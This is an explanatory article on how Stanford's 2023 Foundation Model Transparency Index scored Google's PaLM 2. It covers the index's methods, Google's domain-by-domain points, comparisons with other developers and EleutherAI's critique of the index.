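# How Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index Scored Google's PaLM 2

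## How the index turned public documents into a score of 40

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies tell the public about their most important models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the first edition in October 2023, with one co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at Princeton. They asked the same 100 yes-or-no questions about each of ten companies and gave a point for every yes. Google, which they judged on its language model PaLM 2, got 40 points and came fifth.

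A foundation model is a model trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many uses. PaLM 2 was Google's main foundation model in 2023, announced that May at the company's developer conference, I/O. *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) described a language model in four sizes, trained on text in more than 100 languages and a large quantity of source code, and already used in more than 25 new products and features. Outside programmers could sign up for the PaLM API, a service that let their software send text to the model on Google's computers and receive an answer. Google did not release the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. Outsiders could therefore use PaLM 2 but not inspect its internal workings, and what the public knew about how Google had built it came mostly from what Google chose to publish.

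### Why measure disclosure

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers were disclosing less as their models became more important. Their main example was OpenAI, which said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no further details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The researchers feared a repeat of what happened with social media, where companies kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the harm afterwards.

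Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Kevin Klyman, a master's student there, led the team of eight. Percy Liang, the center's director, advised it. Two of the eight declared that they had worked at Google, Liang as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011–2012 and Shayne Longpre as a student researcher in 2022.

The team wanted disclosure mostly for what other people could do with it. Without it, Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), "regulators can't even pose the right questions", let alone act on labor practices, energy use or copyright. Businesses that build on a model and academics who study it have the same problem. Companies usually reply that the information is proprietary or dangerous to share. The team tried to avoid this objection by asking narrow questions, most of which Bommasani thought a company could answer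 without helping a competitor or a criminal.

The index measures only disclosure, so a company can score well while behaving badly. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point on wages. A developer that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it doesn't earn that point.

### From documents to points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index divides its 100 questions, called indicators, into three domains. Upstream indicators (32) concern what goes into building a model, such as data, human labor and computing power. Model indicators (33) concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. Downstream indicators (35) concern how the developer distributes the model, what rules it sets for users and how the model affects society. The domains contain 23 subdomains, each with two to ten indicators. The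 indicators come from earlier research and public debate, and outside researchers advised on the final list.

Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators cover it. A developer can earn up to ten points on data and up to two on the time and computing power needed to run the model. Another team could reasonably have divided the subjects differently and got a different total from the same documents.

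**Choosing the developer and the model.** The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed ten established companies that had built influential models and that differed in their products, size and willingness to release weights. It scored each company on one flagship model, which the researchers considered its most prominent or most capable, guided by the company's own description. For Google this was PaLM 2. Most downstream indicators also required aarticular distribution channel, and the researchers chose the PaLM API. The score of 40 therefore applies only to PaLM 2 and, for much of the downstream domain, only to access through that API. Developers can be far more open about one model than another. For example, OpenAI released the weights of its speech model Whisper but not those of GPT-4.

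The Foundation Model Transparency Index used only information that the developer itself had made public by September 15, 2023. For Google, the researchers started with seven documents: the PaLM 2 technical report, a policy on prohibited uses, and five pages for programmers, including the terms of service and safety guidance. For each indicator, they also ran web searches that combined the model's name with set keywords, limited the results to the developer's website, and read the first ten. They used a private browser window so that their search histories would not affect the results, and kept archived copies of the evidence. If they found nothing, they treated the information as undisclosed.

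Searching only one website could miss relevant pages from a company with as many web addresses as Google. The protocol names ai.google as the site to search, which excludes pages on blog.google, where Google had announced PaLM 2. Anything the search missed would have had to come up later, when the companies saw their scores.

To earn a point, a developer had to state the information explicitly in its documentation or point explicitly to where it could be found. Vague statements earned nothing, and neither did relevant documents that the developer hadn't linked. A developer that openly said it did *not* do something generally got the point. For example, it could earn the data augmentation point by stating that it added no synthetic data to its training set. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" reports that such statements were extremely rare.

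They applied this rule generously, usually rounding up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point and giving developers the benefit of the doubt in gray areas. They warn that some scores may therefore be higher than the documents deserve. Scoring in whole points can also hide partial disclosure, since a developer that publishes something just short of the threshold gets the same zero as one that publishes nothing.

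Two researchers independently scored each developer on each indicator, recording a 0 or a 1, the source and a written reason. They gave the same score for 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of developer and indicator.

That percentage sounds better than it is, because two people who scored at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

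A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Bommasani and colleagues report 0.67, which counts as "substantial" agreement by a common convention. Chance agreement, calculated from the two published figures, was about 55%, so the scorers' actual agreement was roughly two-thirds of the way from there to 100%.

The two researchers still disagreed on 148 scores, or about fifteen per developer, and settled them by discussion. In some cases one of them had overlooked a document, which was easy to correct. In others they had interpreted the indicator differently, so the final score depends on a judgment that another pair of researchers might not share.

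The researchers then sent each company its 100 scores, with sources and reasons, and gave it two business weeks to reply. A company could challenge a score only by citing information that had been public on September 15, so it could not gain points by publishing something new. All ten companies replied, and eight disputed scores, though Google did not. Those eight challenged an average of 8.75 scores each and gained a net average of 1.25 points. Many objections came from misunderstanding an indicator, so the researchers tightened their definitions. They rechecked all the scores before publishing.

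### The total and the ranking

Google's points by domain were:

6 (of 32 upstream) + 15 (of 33 model) + 19 (of 35 downstream) = 40 (of 100)

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives the same breakdown for all ten developers.

| Developer | Flagship model | Upstream (32) | Model (33) | Downstream (35) | Total (100) |
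|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| **Google** | **PaLM 2** | **6** | **15** | **19** | **40** |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
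| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| *Mean* | | *7.2* | *14.1* | *15.7* | *37* |

Google scored three points above the mean because of the downstream domain, where only OpenAI scored higher. It was slightly below the mean upstream. Three of the four developers ahead of it (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had released their models' weights. Among the seven developers that had not, Google ranked second, eight points behind OpenAI.

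Fortune (2023) summed up the results as "everyone failed". The index has no pass mark, but only two of the ten developers earned more than half of the points. Amazon's last place should be judged somewhat less harshly, as Fortune noted, because its model was still in private preview.

### Why one chart gives Google 41%

One chart in the paper lists Google's average as 41% in its bottom row. That figure comes from averaging the same scores in a different way.

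The chart covers 13 of the 23 subdomains and shows the percentage of points each developer earned in each one. Google earned 20% for Data, 0% for Data Labor, 14% for Compute, 75% for Methods, 67% for Model Basics, 33% for Model Access, 80% for Capabilities, 29% for Risks, 40% for Model Mitigations, 71% for Distribution, 60% for Usage Policy, 33% for Feedback and 14% for Impact. The simple average of these percentages is 41.2%.

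This average gives every subdomain the same weight, whatever its size. One more point in Feedback, which has three indicators, would raise Google's average by 2.6 percentage points, while one more point in Data, which has ten, would raise it by only 0.8. Google did worst in some of the largest subdomains, so equal weighting raises its average. It earned 29 of the 76 points in those 13 subdomains, or 38%. The chart leaves out ten subdomains of two or three indicators each, where Google earned 11 of 24 points, bringing its total to 40.

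The difference between the ranking and the chart is too small to matter for Google, but it is larger for AI21 Labs, which has 25 points in the ranking and an average of 20% in the chart. The total out of 100 is the number to quote.

### The 60 points Google missed

At least one other developer earned 42 of the 60 points that Google missed. No developer earned the remaining 18.

| Domain | Missed by Google | Earned by another developer | Earned by nobody |
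|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Model | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Downstream | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 18 |

(These counts follow the paper's score tables, which differ from its prose in several places. For example, the prose includes steps to reduce copyrighted material in the training data among the six upstream indicators that nobody earned. In the table Hugging Face has that point, and the row with no points is the one on personal information in the data.)

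The 42 points matter because Bommasani and colleagues treat a competitor's disclosure as evidence that disclosure is feasible. They reason that if one company publishes a fact and stays in business, publishing it is unlikely to seriously damage another. The score tables allow a rough test of how well this applies to Google. For 22 of the 42 points, at least one company that disclosed the information had, like Google, not released its model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere account for most of these 22, and it is hard to see why Google could not have made the same disclosures.

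Only developers that had released their weights earned the other 20 points, and the argument is weaker for these. To earn a few of them, Google would have had to change how it released PaLM 2, for instance by giving outsiders full access to the model or to its training data. It could have earned others, such as the point for disclosing the energy used in training, by adding a sentence to the technical report.

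For 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one of the ten developers earned the point, but no single developer earned more than 54 points. The scores are therefore good evidence that Google could have disclosed any one of a long list of things without serious harm to its business, but weaker evidence that it could have disclosed all of them together, since none of the ten had done so.

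## What Google disclosed about PaLM 2 and how it was built

Google described PaLM 2 mainly in a technical report, which came with a model card, a short standard summary of a model's make-up, intended uses, test results and limits. The report was 91 pages long, according to *PaLM 2 release* (2023), an issue of the newsletter The Memo published the day after the launch. Google received no points on the index for most of those pages. Of its 40 points, 6 were in the upstream category and 15 were for the model itself.

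| Subdomain (indicators) | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (10) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Data Labor (7) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Data Access (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute (7) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Methods (4) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Data Mitigations (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Upstream (32)** | **6** | **7** | **5** |
| Model Basics (6) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model Access (3) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities (5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
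| Limitations (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risks (7) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model Mitigations (5) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Trustworthiness (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inference (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model (33)** | **15** | **20** | **15** |

Bommasani and colleagues published a criterion for every indicator, but their paper rarely explains why a model scored zero on a particular indicator. Readers have to infer most of the reasons by comparing Google's disclosures with the criteria.

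### Training data and the people who worked on it

Google earned two points for data, one for curation (how a developer cleans and organizes its data) and one for augmentation (what it adds). On curation, Google had disclosed that it removed duplicate documents. *Part 5* of a conference tutorial on language models (Okazaki, 2023) described two additions to the training text. Google had labeled some of the text by toxicity and inserted sequences to test the model's memory later. Either could explain the augmentation point.

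Google missed the point for data sources, which only Hugging Face earned. To earn it, a developer had to name sources that a reader could identify, such as websites, databases or data providers. A phrase like "sourced from the Internet" was too vague. According to Futurum Group's *Google I/O 2023* (2023), an industry analyst's note, the technical report gave only broad categories, such as web documents, books, mathematics and conversational data. A later product page, Google's *PaLM 2*, is no more specific. It mentions programming languages, equations, scientific papers and web pages.

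No developer earned the point for data creators, which required some description of the people who produced the training data. Google says it shared an analysis of how people are represented in the data, but that analysis covers the people mentioned in the text, who mostly didn't write it.

Four developers earned the point for filtering out harmful content, but Google did not. Its toxicity labels probably didn't count because labeling a document doesn't remove it from the training data.

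The zero for privacy is harder to understand. Developers could earn this point by disclosing any step they took to address personal information in the data, including steps to make the model less likely to output it. Google removed duplicates partly to reduce memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce its training text word for word, which can expose private details. Google also tested for memorization. As Okazaki explains, it gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each planted 100-token sequence to see how it would continue. PaLM 2 had memorized less of its training data than PaLM, its 2022 predecessor, but it memorized repeated sequences more strongly. This may be because removing duplicates made the remaining repetition more unusual.

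That seems close to what the criterion covers. The researchers may have wanted a statement specifically about personal information, but Google had a reasonable case for the point and did not argue it.

Google had no such case on data labor. The seven indicators cover where in the process people collected, labeled or checked data, who employed them, in which countries, for what wages, with what instructions and protections, and which outside organizations helped to build the model. Google was the only one of the six highest-scoring developers to earn none of these points. Some would have required very little; for example, a developer that had built its model alone could earn the last one by saying so.

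Google earned neither of the two points for data access, which required a developer to let outsiders search or download its training data. Only Hugging Face and Stability AI earned them.

### Hardware, software and training methods

According to TechCrunch, the only technical details Google gave about PaLM 2 at the launch were that it had used JAX, a software library for machine learning, and TPU v4, a chip that Google designs. These details probably account for two of PaLM 2's points on the index. Bommasani and colleagues give JAX as an example of a core framework, and Google's reference to its own infrastructure shows who owned the hardware.

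Google's disclosures about PaLM 2's hardware were not enough for the compute hardware point, which required the number of chips as well as the type. The paper's example of a sufficient answer is "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs", and a developer could round the number to one significant figure. Google had disclosed more about PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips (Synced, 2023).

Google also missed the points for training time, energy use and carbon emissions, all of which Meta earned for Llama 2. No developer earned the point for the total amount of computation used in training.

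Methods was Google's best upstream subdomain, with three points out of four. Google earned points for disclosing core frameworks, the stages of development, and dependencies such as external tools. It did not earn the point for model objectives, which required describing what each stage was meant to change in the model. The description could be technical, like the mathematical function that training minimizes, or as simple as "making the model less harmful".

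Google says that it trained PaLM 2 on "a variety of different tasks". This implies more than one training objective, but doesn't identify the objectives or the stage each belonged to. If the technical report was similarly general, that would explain why PaLM 2 scored zero for objectives. Of the six developers that earned the point for listing their training stages, only Google missed the point for objectives. OpenAI earned both points for GPT-4, even though it had announced that it would not disclose the training method.

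### The two numbers that leaked

A week after the launch, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported two figures Google had withheld. According to internal documents CNBC had seen, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters, or weights, and Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Google declined to comment. CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI attributed their secrecy to competition, and that a senior Google scientist, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, had resigned that February over the company's lack of transparency.

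The leaked figures are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

PaLM 2: 6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations

By these figures, PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM but took about three times as much computation to train. According to Synced, the technical report also described the largest PaLM 2 as significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but trained with more computing power.

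The leak did not raise Google's score, because the index sensibly counted only what developers had made public themselves. The Memo listed the figures as "confirmed by CNBC", but Google, the only party that could confirm them, had not done so.

The criteria for data size and model size were also easy to meet, since each required only one significant figure. The paper's example of an acceptable data size is "4 trillion tokens", which matches the leaked figure when rounded. CNBC had published more precise numbers four months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence on September 15, so confirming the leak would probably have told competitors only a little more.

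Google's disclosures about PaLM are the best evidence that it could have disclosed more about PaLM 2. Google published the older model's parameter count, the number of tokens it was trained on and the chips used to train it. Under the 2023 criteria, those details would probably have earned three points that PaLM 2 missed. Disclosing them for PaLM 2 would have raised Google's total from 40 to 43.

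### The finished model

Google earned four of the six points for model basics. It disclosed the kinds of input and output, gave some description of the architecture, and gathered the key information in one document. It named four sizes of PaLM 2 (Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn) but gave no parameter counts, so it and seven other developers missed the point for model size. It also missed the point for listing the model's components, which went only to the three developers that released their weights.

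The PaLM API earned Google one of the three points for access. Another required access to the model's weights. The third required a clear procedure for granting access, including where to apply, how the developer chose among applicants and when it would decide. OpenAI earned the third point with a program for researchers that promised a decision in four to six weeks. Bommasani and colleagues found that several developers had application forms but left out parts of the procedure.

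Google scored four out of five points on capabilities. It described and demonstrated what PaLM 2 could do, and it published results on standard tests, which the researchers assumed outsiders could repeat. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about what a word in a sentence refers to, PaLM 2 scored 90.9% and GPT-4 87.5%, according to The Memo. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the best version of PaLM 2 scored 81.2% and GPT-4 86.4%. Google missed the point for evaluation by an independent party, which required the results to be public and mentioned in the developer's own documents.

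The criteria for limitations were looser. Google earned one point because third parties could test PaLM 2's limitations, whether or not anyone had, and another for describing them. It did not earn the point for demonstrating them with examples the general public could follow, which only Cohere received.

Google earned none of the four points for trustworthiness and inference. The two trustworthiness points covered tests of properties such as robustness and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Cohere and AI21 Labs earned both with results from HELM, a benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also created. The other two points covered inference, which means running the trained model. Google advertises "faster inference" and lower serving costs for PaLM 2, but to earn a point it had to report the time or computation needed for a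 specified task on specified hardware.

### Tests for bias and toxicity

Only Google and Meta earned points for evaluating unintentional harm, such as bias and toxic language, and for doing so in a way outsiders could reproduce. A developer had to publish measurements of more than one such harm by the time it released the model. Okazaki summarizes the tests in Google's technical report.

To test for bias, Google used the Bias Benchmark for QA, a public set of more than 58,000 questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer. For example, a passage might mention a boy and a girl in a math class, and the model is asked which of them is bad at math. The right answer is then that nobody can tell. Other passages include the information needed to answer. The benchmark is normally multiple choice, but Google had PaLM 2 write its own answers.

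When the passage contained the answer, PaLM 2 was right 91.4% of the time. Biased answers made up 38.2% of its errors, or about 3% of all its answers to these questions, and showed no systematic pattern. When the passage did not contain the answer, PaLM 2 was right only 0.6% of the time. It usually made something up, and biased answers were 15.3 percentage points more common than answers that went against the stereotype. The format probably lowered the score on these questions, because a model can pick "unknown" from a list more easily than it can produce that answer unprompted. A programmer building a question-answering product would still want to know about the result.

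Google tested toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. It had PaLM 2 continue 38,000 non-toxic openings and measured how often the continuations were toxic. It then repeated the test with a low-toxicity label added to each prompt, like the labels it had put in the training data. The label significantly reduced toxic continuations. Google had the model choose the most likely next token at every step, which made the test easier to repeat by removing randomness.

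Futurum Group reports much worse results for hostile prompts. PaLM 2 gave toxic responses more than 30% of the time to openly toxic prompts and 60% of the time to implicitly harmful ones. Futurum doesn't explain in its note how Google chose the prompts or scored the answers, so these rates are not comparable with the results for non-toxic openings.

OpenAI had also published a toxicity figure. Okazaki notes that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI still missed both points for unintentional harm, probably because the figure covered only one kind of harm.

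Google scored zero for describing PaLM 2's risks, probably because it published too little about deliberate misuse. The criterion required developers to describe risks from both ordinary use, such as bias and false statements, and malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation. Google measured the model's bias and toxicity, but its tests all concerned risks from ordinary use. Its policy prohibited certain uses but did not describe how well PaLM 2 could assist with them.

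Six developers earned this point, including Cohere and AI21 Labs, which earned no points for measuring harm themselves. Google's disclosure was arguably more useful than theirs because outsiders can check a number from a public test. Google also missed the points for demonstrating risks, evaluating intentional harm and citing an outside evaluation of risks, which left it with two of seven. Fortune pointed out that Hugging Face, which ranked second overall, earned no points for risks or mitigations.

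Google earned points for describing and evaluating its mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a model's risks. The toxicity labels are a likely reason it earned the evaluation point. Google missed the point for demonstrating mitigations with examples, which Meta and OpenAI earned. No developer earned the other two mitigation points.

### How PaLM 2 compared with GPT-4 and Claude 2

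OpenAI finished eight points ahead of Google, leading by one point upstream, five in the model domain and two downstream. OpenAI earned 16 points that Google missed, while Google earned eight that OpenAI missed.

In the upstream domain, OpenAI earned points for harmful-data filtering, labor protections, privacy measures and model objectives, while Google earned others for data augmentation, core frameworks and dependencies. In the model domain, Google gained an advantage by describing its architecture and earning two points for unintentional harm. OpenAI earned eight points there that Google did not. Four were for risks, and the others were for its procedure for granting access, an outside evaluation of capabilities, examples of mitigations, and a test of trustworthiness. Much of the gap therefore came from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-4's risks and its use of outside evaluators, not from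 greater openness about how it built the model.

One of OpenAI's eight points is questionable. The researchers gave it credit for an evaluation of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce, although they gave no developer the point for rigorously evaluating intentional harm. Without the reproducibility point, the gap would have been seven.

In the model domain, Google's results were much closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's. Google and Anthropic each earned 15 points and had the same score on 29 of the 33 indicators, an agreement rate of 0.88. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.67 for Google and OpenAI. All four differences between Google and Anthropic were in the Risks subdomain. Google earned the two points for unintentional harm, while Anthropic earned the points for describing risks and for an outside evaluation. Sixteen of the 29 matching scores were zeros, so the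 agreement partly reflects what neither company disclosed.

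## What Google disclosed about PaLM 2's distribution, policies and use

Google scored highest in the downstream domain, where it earned 19 of 35 points (54%), compared with 45% in the model domain and 19% in the upstream domain. A company that sells access to a model has to write down much of what the downstream indicators cover anyway, because its customers need terms of service, a privacy policy and instructions.

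| Subdomain (indicators) | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Points nobody earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (7) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Usage Policy (5) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model Behavior Policy (3) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| User Interface (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| User Data Protection (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model Updates (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Impact (7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
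| Downstream Documentation (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Downstream (35)** | **19** | **21** | **18** | **8** |

In their paper, Bommasani and colleagues don't link individual points to the seven Google documents they started from, but the documents' subjects suggest some likely sources. For example, one page covered the regions where the PaLM API was available, which is one way to disclose who can use a model.

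### Access, updates and instructions

Google earned all three points for model updates. The first required version numbers that showed programmers whether the model behind each number could change. The second required a log describing each change clearly enough for a technical reader. The third required an explanation of what happened when the developer retired a model and what users should do, such as moving to a newer version. These disclosures matter to anyone whose product depends on the PaLM API, because Google ran the model on its own computers and could change or withdraw it. Only five developers earned all three, and of those only Google and OpenAI had not released their models' weights.

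Google also earned both points for documentation, one for gathering most of the information a programmer needed in one place and one for guidance on responsible use, such as how to adjust the API's settings or add safeguards. Google's safety guidance page offers guidance of this kind.

The researchers generally had to try the products themselves to score the user interface. A developer earned one point for telling users that they were dealing with an AI system, which model it was and that a machine had generated the output, and a second for giving them disclaimers about using the model. The standard was low, and developers often met it by showing the model's name somewhere on the screen and linking to their terms at sign-up. Google earned both points, but Anthropic missed the first because its only notice was the text "Message Claude".

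Google earned distribution points for describing its release process, its distribution channels, its own products that used PaLM 2, the license and the terms of service. Its launch announcement about products that used the model is the kind of disclosure that counts toward the products indicator. Of the seven developers that had not released their weights, only Google and Cohere earned the license point.

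Google did not earn the point for explaining how it decides whether to release a model. Disclosing a general company policy would have been enough, but only Hugging Face earned this point. Google also did not earn the point for disclosing a way to detect text generated by PaLM 2. Only Stability AI earned that point, for its image model, though a developer with no detection method could have earned it by saying so.

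### Rules for users and for the model

Google earned three of the five points for its usage policy. Two were for disclosing who could use PaLM 2 and what they could use it for. The third, which only Google and Inflection earned, was for disclosing whether users receive a reason when the company acts against them, for example by banning them. A developer could also earn this point by disclosing that it gives no reasons, so Google's point doesn't by itself prove that banned users got an explanation.

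Google did not earn the index's point for disclosing its enforcement protocol, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI did. The point required a developer to explain how it detects prohibited users and uses, what it does about them and what procedure it follows. A sentence reserving the right to close accounts was not enough. OpenAI and Inflection earned the point for disclosing a way to appeal, but Google did not. According to the index, a programmer who lost access to the PaLM API had no published way to contest the decision.

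A model behavior policy restricts what the model itself may do, for instance by prohibiting it from generating child sexual abuse material, whereas a usage policy restricts the people using it. Google earned none of the three points for model behavior. Developers could earn these points by disclosing what the model may and may not do, how they enforce those limits, and how the model should respond when a user attempts something prohibited, such as writing spam. Meta and four other developers also scored zero. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to immature norms in this area, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection each earned two of the points.

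Google missed 16 downstream points. Other developers that kept their model weights private earned five of these, all concerning enforcement, appeals or the model's behavior. Google could most easily have closed these five gaps, since doing so would have required it to describe its procedures but not to reveal anything about how it built PaLM 2.

### Feedback, user data and impact

Most of Google's remaining downstream gaps were industry-wide. All ten developers scored the same on user data protection. Each disclosed how it stores and shares user data and what it may use the data for, but none explained how an outside party could get access to usage data. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies may see little need for an access protocol because few of them share this data. Companies could have earned the point by saying that they didn't share it, although their privacy policies often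 allowed them to.

Google, like every developer except Amazon, offered a way to send feedback. No developer summarized the feedback or government inquiries it had received. Google's failure to summarize government inquiries is a little surprising, because Bommasani and colleagues based some of their downstream indicators on the reports that internet companies publish about their older services, and they cite Google's as an example.

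Impact was the lowest-scoring subdomain in the index, averaging 11%. Google earned one of the seven points, for disclosing a mechanism for monitoring how people used PaLM 2. It did not earn the point for disclosing how many applications depended on the model. Only the three developers whose model weights could be downloaded earned that point, because Hugging Face's website shows which of the small applications it hosts use a given model. The researchers admit that this is a poor substitute for a real count.

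No developer earned any of the other five impact points, which covered the market sectors a model affects, the number of people it affects, reports on its use, its use by country, and any way for users to seek redress for harm. Google's silence is harder to excuse because it earned the monitoring point, and a company that tracks use presumably knows something about it. A developer could have earned the redress point just by stating that it offered no redress.

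### EleutherAI's objections

Later that October, Lambert (2023) and three co-authors published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. It also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open language models. The critics acknowledge that they had an interest in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOMZ, the model the researchers used to score Hugging Face, or belonged to institutions that had.

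The critics first charged that the index favored companies that sell models as a service. In their view, a model is a research product that people can document once and then download, while a hosted service is a commercial product with customers, terms and moderators. Questions about banned users, appeals and notices in a user interface make sense only for the service. The critics counted more than ten indicators that did not apply to BLOOMZ. For example, Hugging Face could not know how many people a downloadable model affected, and secretly monitoring them would have been a breach of trust.

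They also thought the index gave far too little weight to releasing a model. By their count, access to weights and training data was worth three points out of 100. The index team had told them privately that a developer releasing its weights could earn six points, three for model access and three for model updates. EleutherAI pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. PaLM 2 had earned four. The critics were persuasive on this point, at least, because Meta, which lets anyone download its model, scored only two points more than Google on the team's own list.

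The second charge was that companies could earn points for trivial disclosures. EleutherAI's main example was again GPT-4, which received half the points for Methods and Model Basics although, in the critics' view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. They predicted the index would become "pay-to-win", with large companies hiring people to write a document for every indicator and small research groups falling behind.

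The original version of the critique wrongly said that the index did not reward the release of weights at all. EleutherAI later corrected this and expressed regret for the oversight. The critics' score for Hugging Face's BLOOMZ also fell from 87% to 85% between versions. With either score, Hugging Face would be far ahead of everyone else and Google would still be fifth.

### The case for counting deployment

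Bommasani and colleagues included the downstream domain because, they argued, earlier work on transparency concentrated on data and models even though people feel the effects of AI most directly through its use. They recognized that a developer that releases its weights may lose the ability to monitor them, but thought it could still be fully transparent by stating clearly what it does and does not monitor. EleutherAI considered it unreasonable to penalize researchers for failing to deny practices that nobody would suspect them of.

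The team came closest to replying publicly in the comments under *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), AI as Normal Technology's post introducing the index. A reader named Nathan, apparently Lambert, objected that Llama 2 and BLOOMZ had scored too close to GPT-4. The team agreed that the open developers did much better on disclosing how they had built their models, but said it had wanted "a more expansive view of transparency". This reply addresses the complaint about scope but not the one about trivial disclosures. Lambert also reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, had privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to act despite them.

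Bommasani and colleagues concede several of the critics' points in the paper. They warn that companies could use transparency to fend off regulation, and could raise their scores with small disclosures on easy indicators. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, they added a limitation called "uneven costs", acknowledging that companies with larger legal teams, or more staff to write documentation, are likely to do better. This is close to the "pay-to-win" charge, although they don't mention EleutherAI in that passage.

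### Google's score without the downstream domain

If the index favored companies that sell access to their models, Google, among others, should have benefited. A simple test is to remove the downstream domain and rank the developers on the remaining 65 indicators.

| Developer | Full score (of 100) | Without downstream (of 65) | Percentage of the 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 53 | 37 | 57% |
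| Meta | 54 | 36 | 55% |
| Stability AI | 47 | 29 | 45% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 27 | 42% |
| **Google** | **40** | **21** | **32%** |
| Anthropic | 36 | 20 | 31% |
| Cohere | 34 | 19 | 29% |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 11 | 17% |
| Inflection | 21 | 7 | 11% |
| Amazon | 12 | 6 | 9% |

Without the downstream domain, Google still ranks fifth, but its score falls from 40% to 32%. That is just below the ten developers' average, whereas its full score was three points above average. The gap between Google and Hugging Face also grows, from 13 percentage points to 25. This supports a milder version of the first charge. EleutherAI had argued similarly that the open models came out ahead despite the bias, so the true gap must be larger than the scores suggest.

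Removing the whole domain is a crude test, however, because many downstream indicators apply to open models too. Developers that had released their weights scored slightly higher on these indicators on average, at 49% against 43% for the others. Google and Meta scored the same on 32 of the 35, although Meta had released Llama 2's weights and Google had kept PaLM 2's private.

A narrower test removes only the four indicators that EleutherAI named as examples of questions for commercial services: permitted users, reasons for enforcement, appeals, and telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. Google earned three of these points, Meta two and Hugging Face one. Without them, Google has 37 points out of 96 and again ranks fifth. The bias in these indicators gave Google only a point or two relative to the leaders.

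Neither recount settles the charge about trivial disclosures, because removing indicators doesn't change how good a disclosure had to be to earn a point. Google's remaining 21 points include two for stating that PaLM 2 takes in text and produces text. All ten developers earned these two points by describing their models' inputs and outputs. PaLM 2 also outscored GPT-4 on Methods and Model Basics, even though Google had withheld the model's size. A proper test of the charge would require reading the evidence behind each of Google's 40 points and judging whether a programmer, researcher or regulator could use it.

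The scores are also a poor test of the "pay-to-win" prediction, which was about what companies would do once they knew the questions. In September 2023, companies had not yet had a chance to write for the index. Google and Amazon had ample staff to write documentation, but their scoring below Stability AI, a startup, is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. For the 2025 edition, Bommasani and colleagues set stricter requirements for several indicators "to ensure that disclosures provide useful information".

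## Google's response and its scores since

Google and AI21 Labs were the only companies of the ten that did not contest their draft scores in 2023. The correspondence was private, and Bommasani and colleagues don't explain in their paper why the two companies didn't contest them.

Contesting them would probably not have changed Google's rank. The average gain among the companies that objected, 1.25 points, would have given Google:

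40 + 1.25 = 41.25 points
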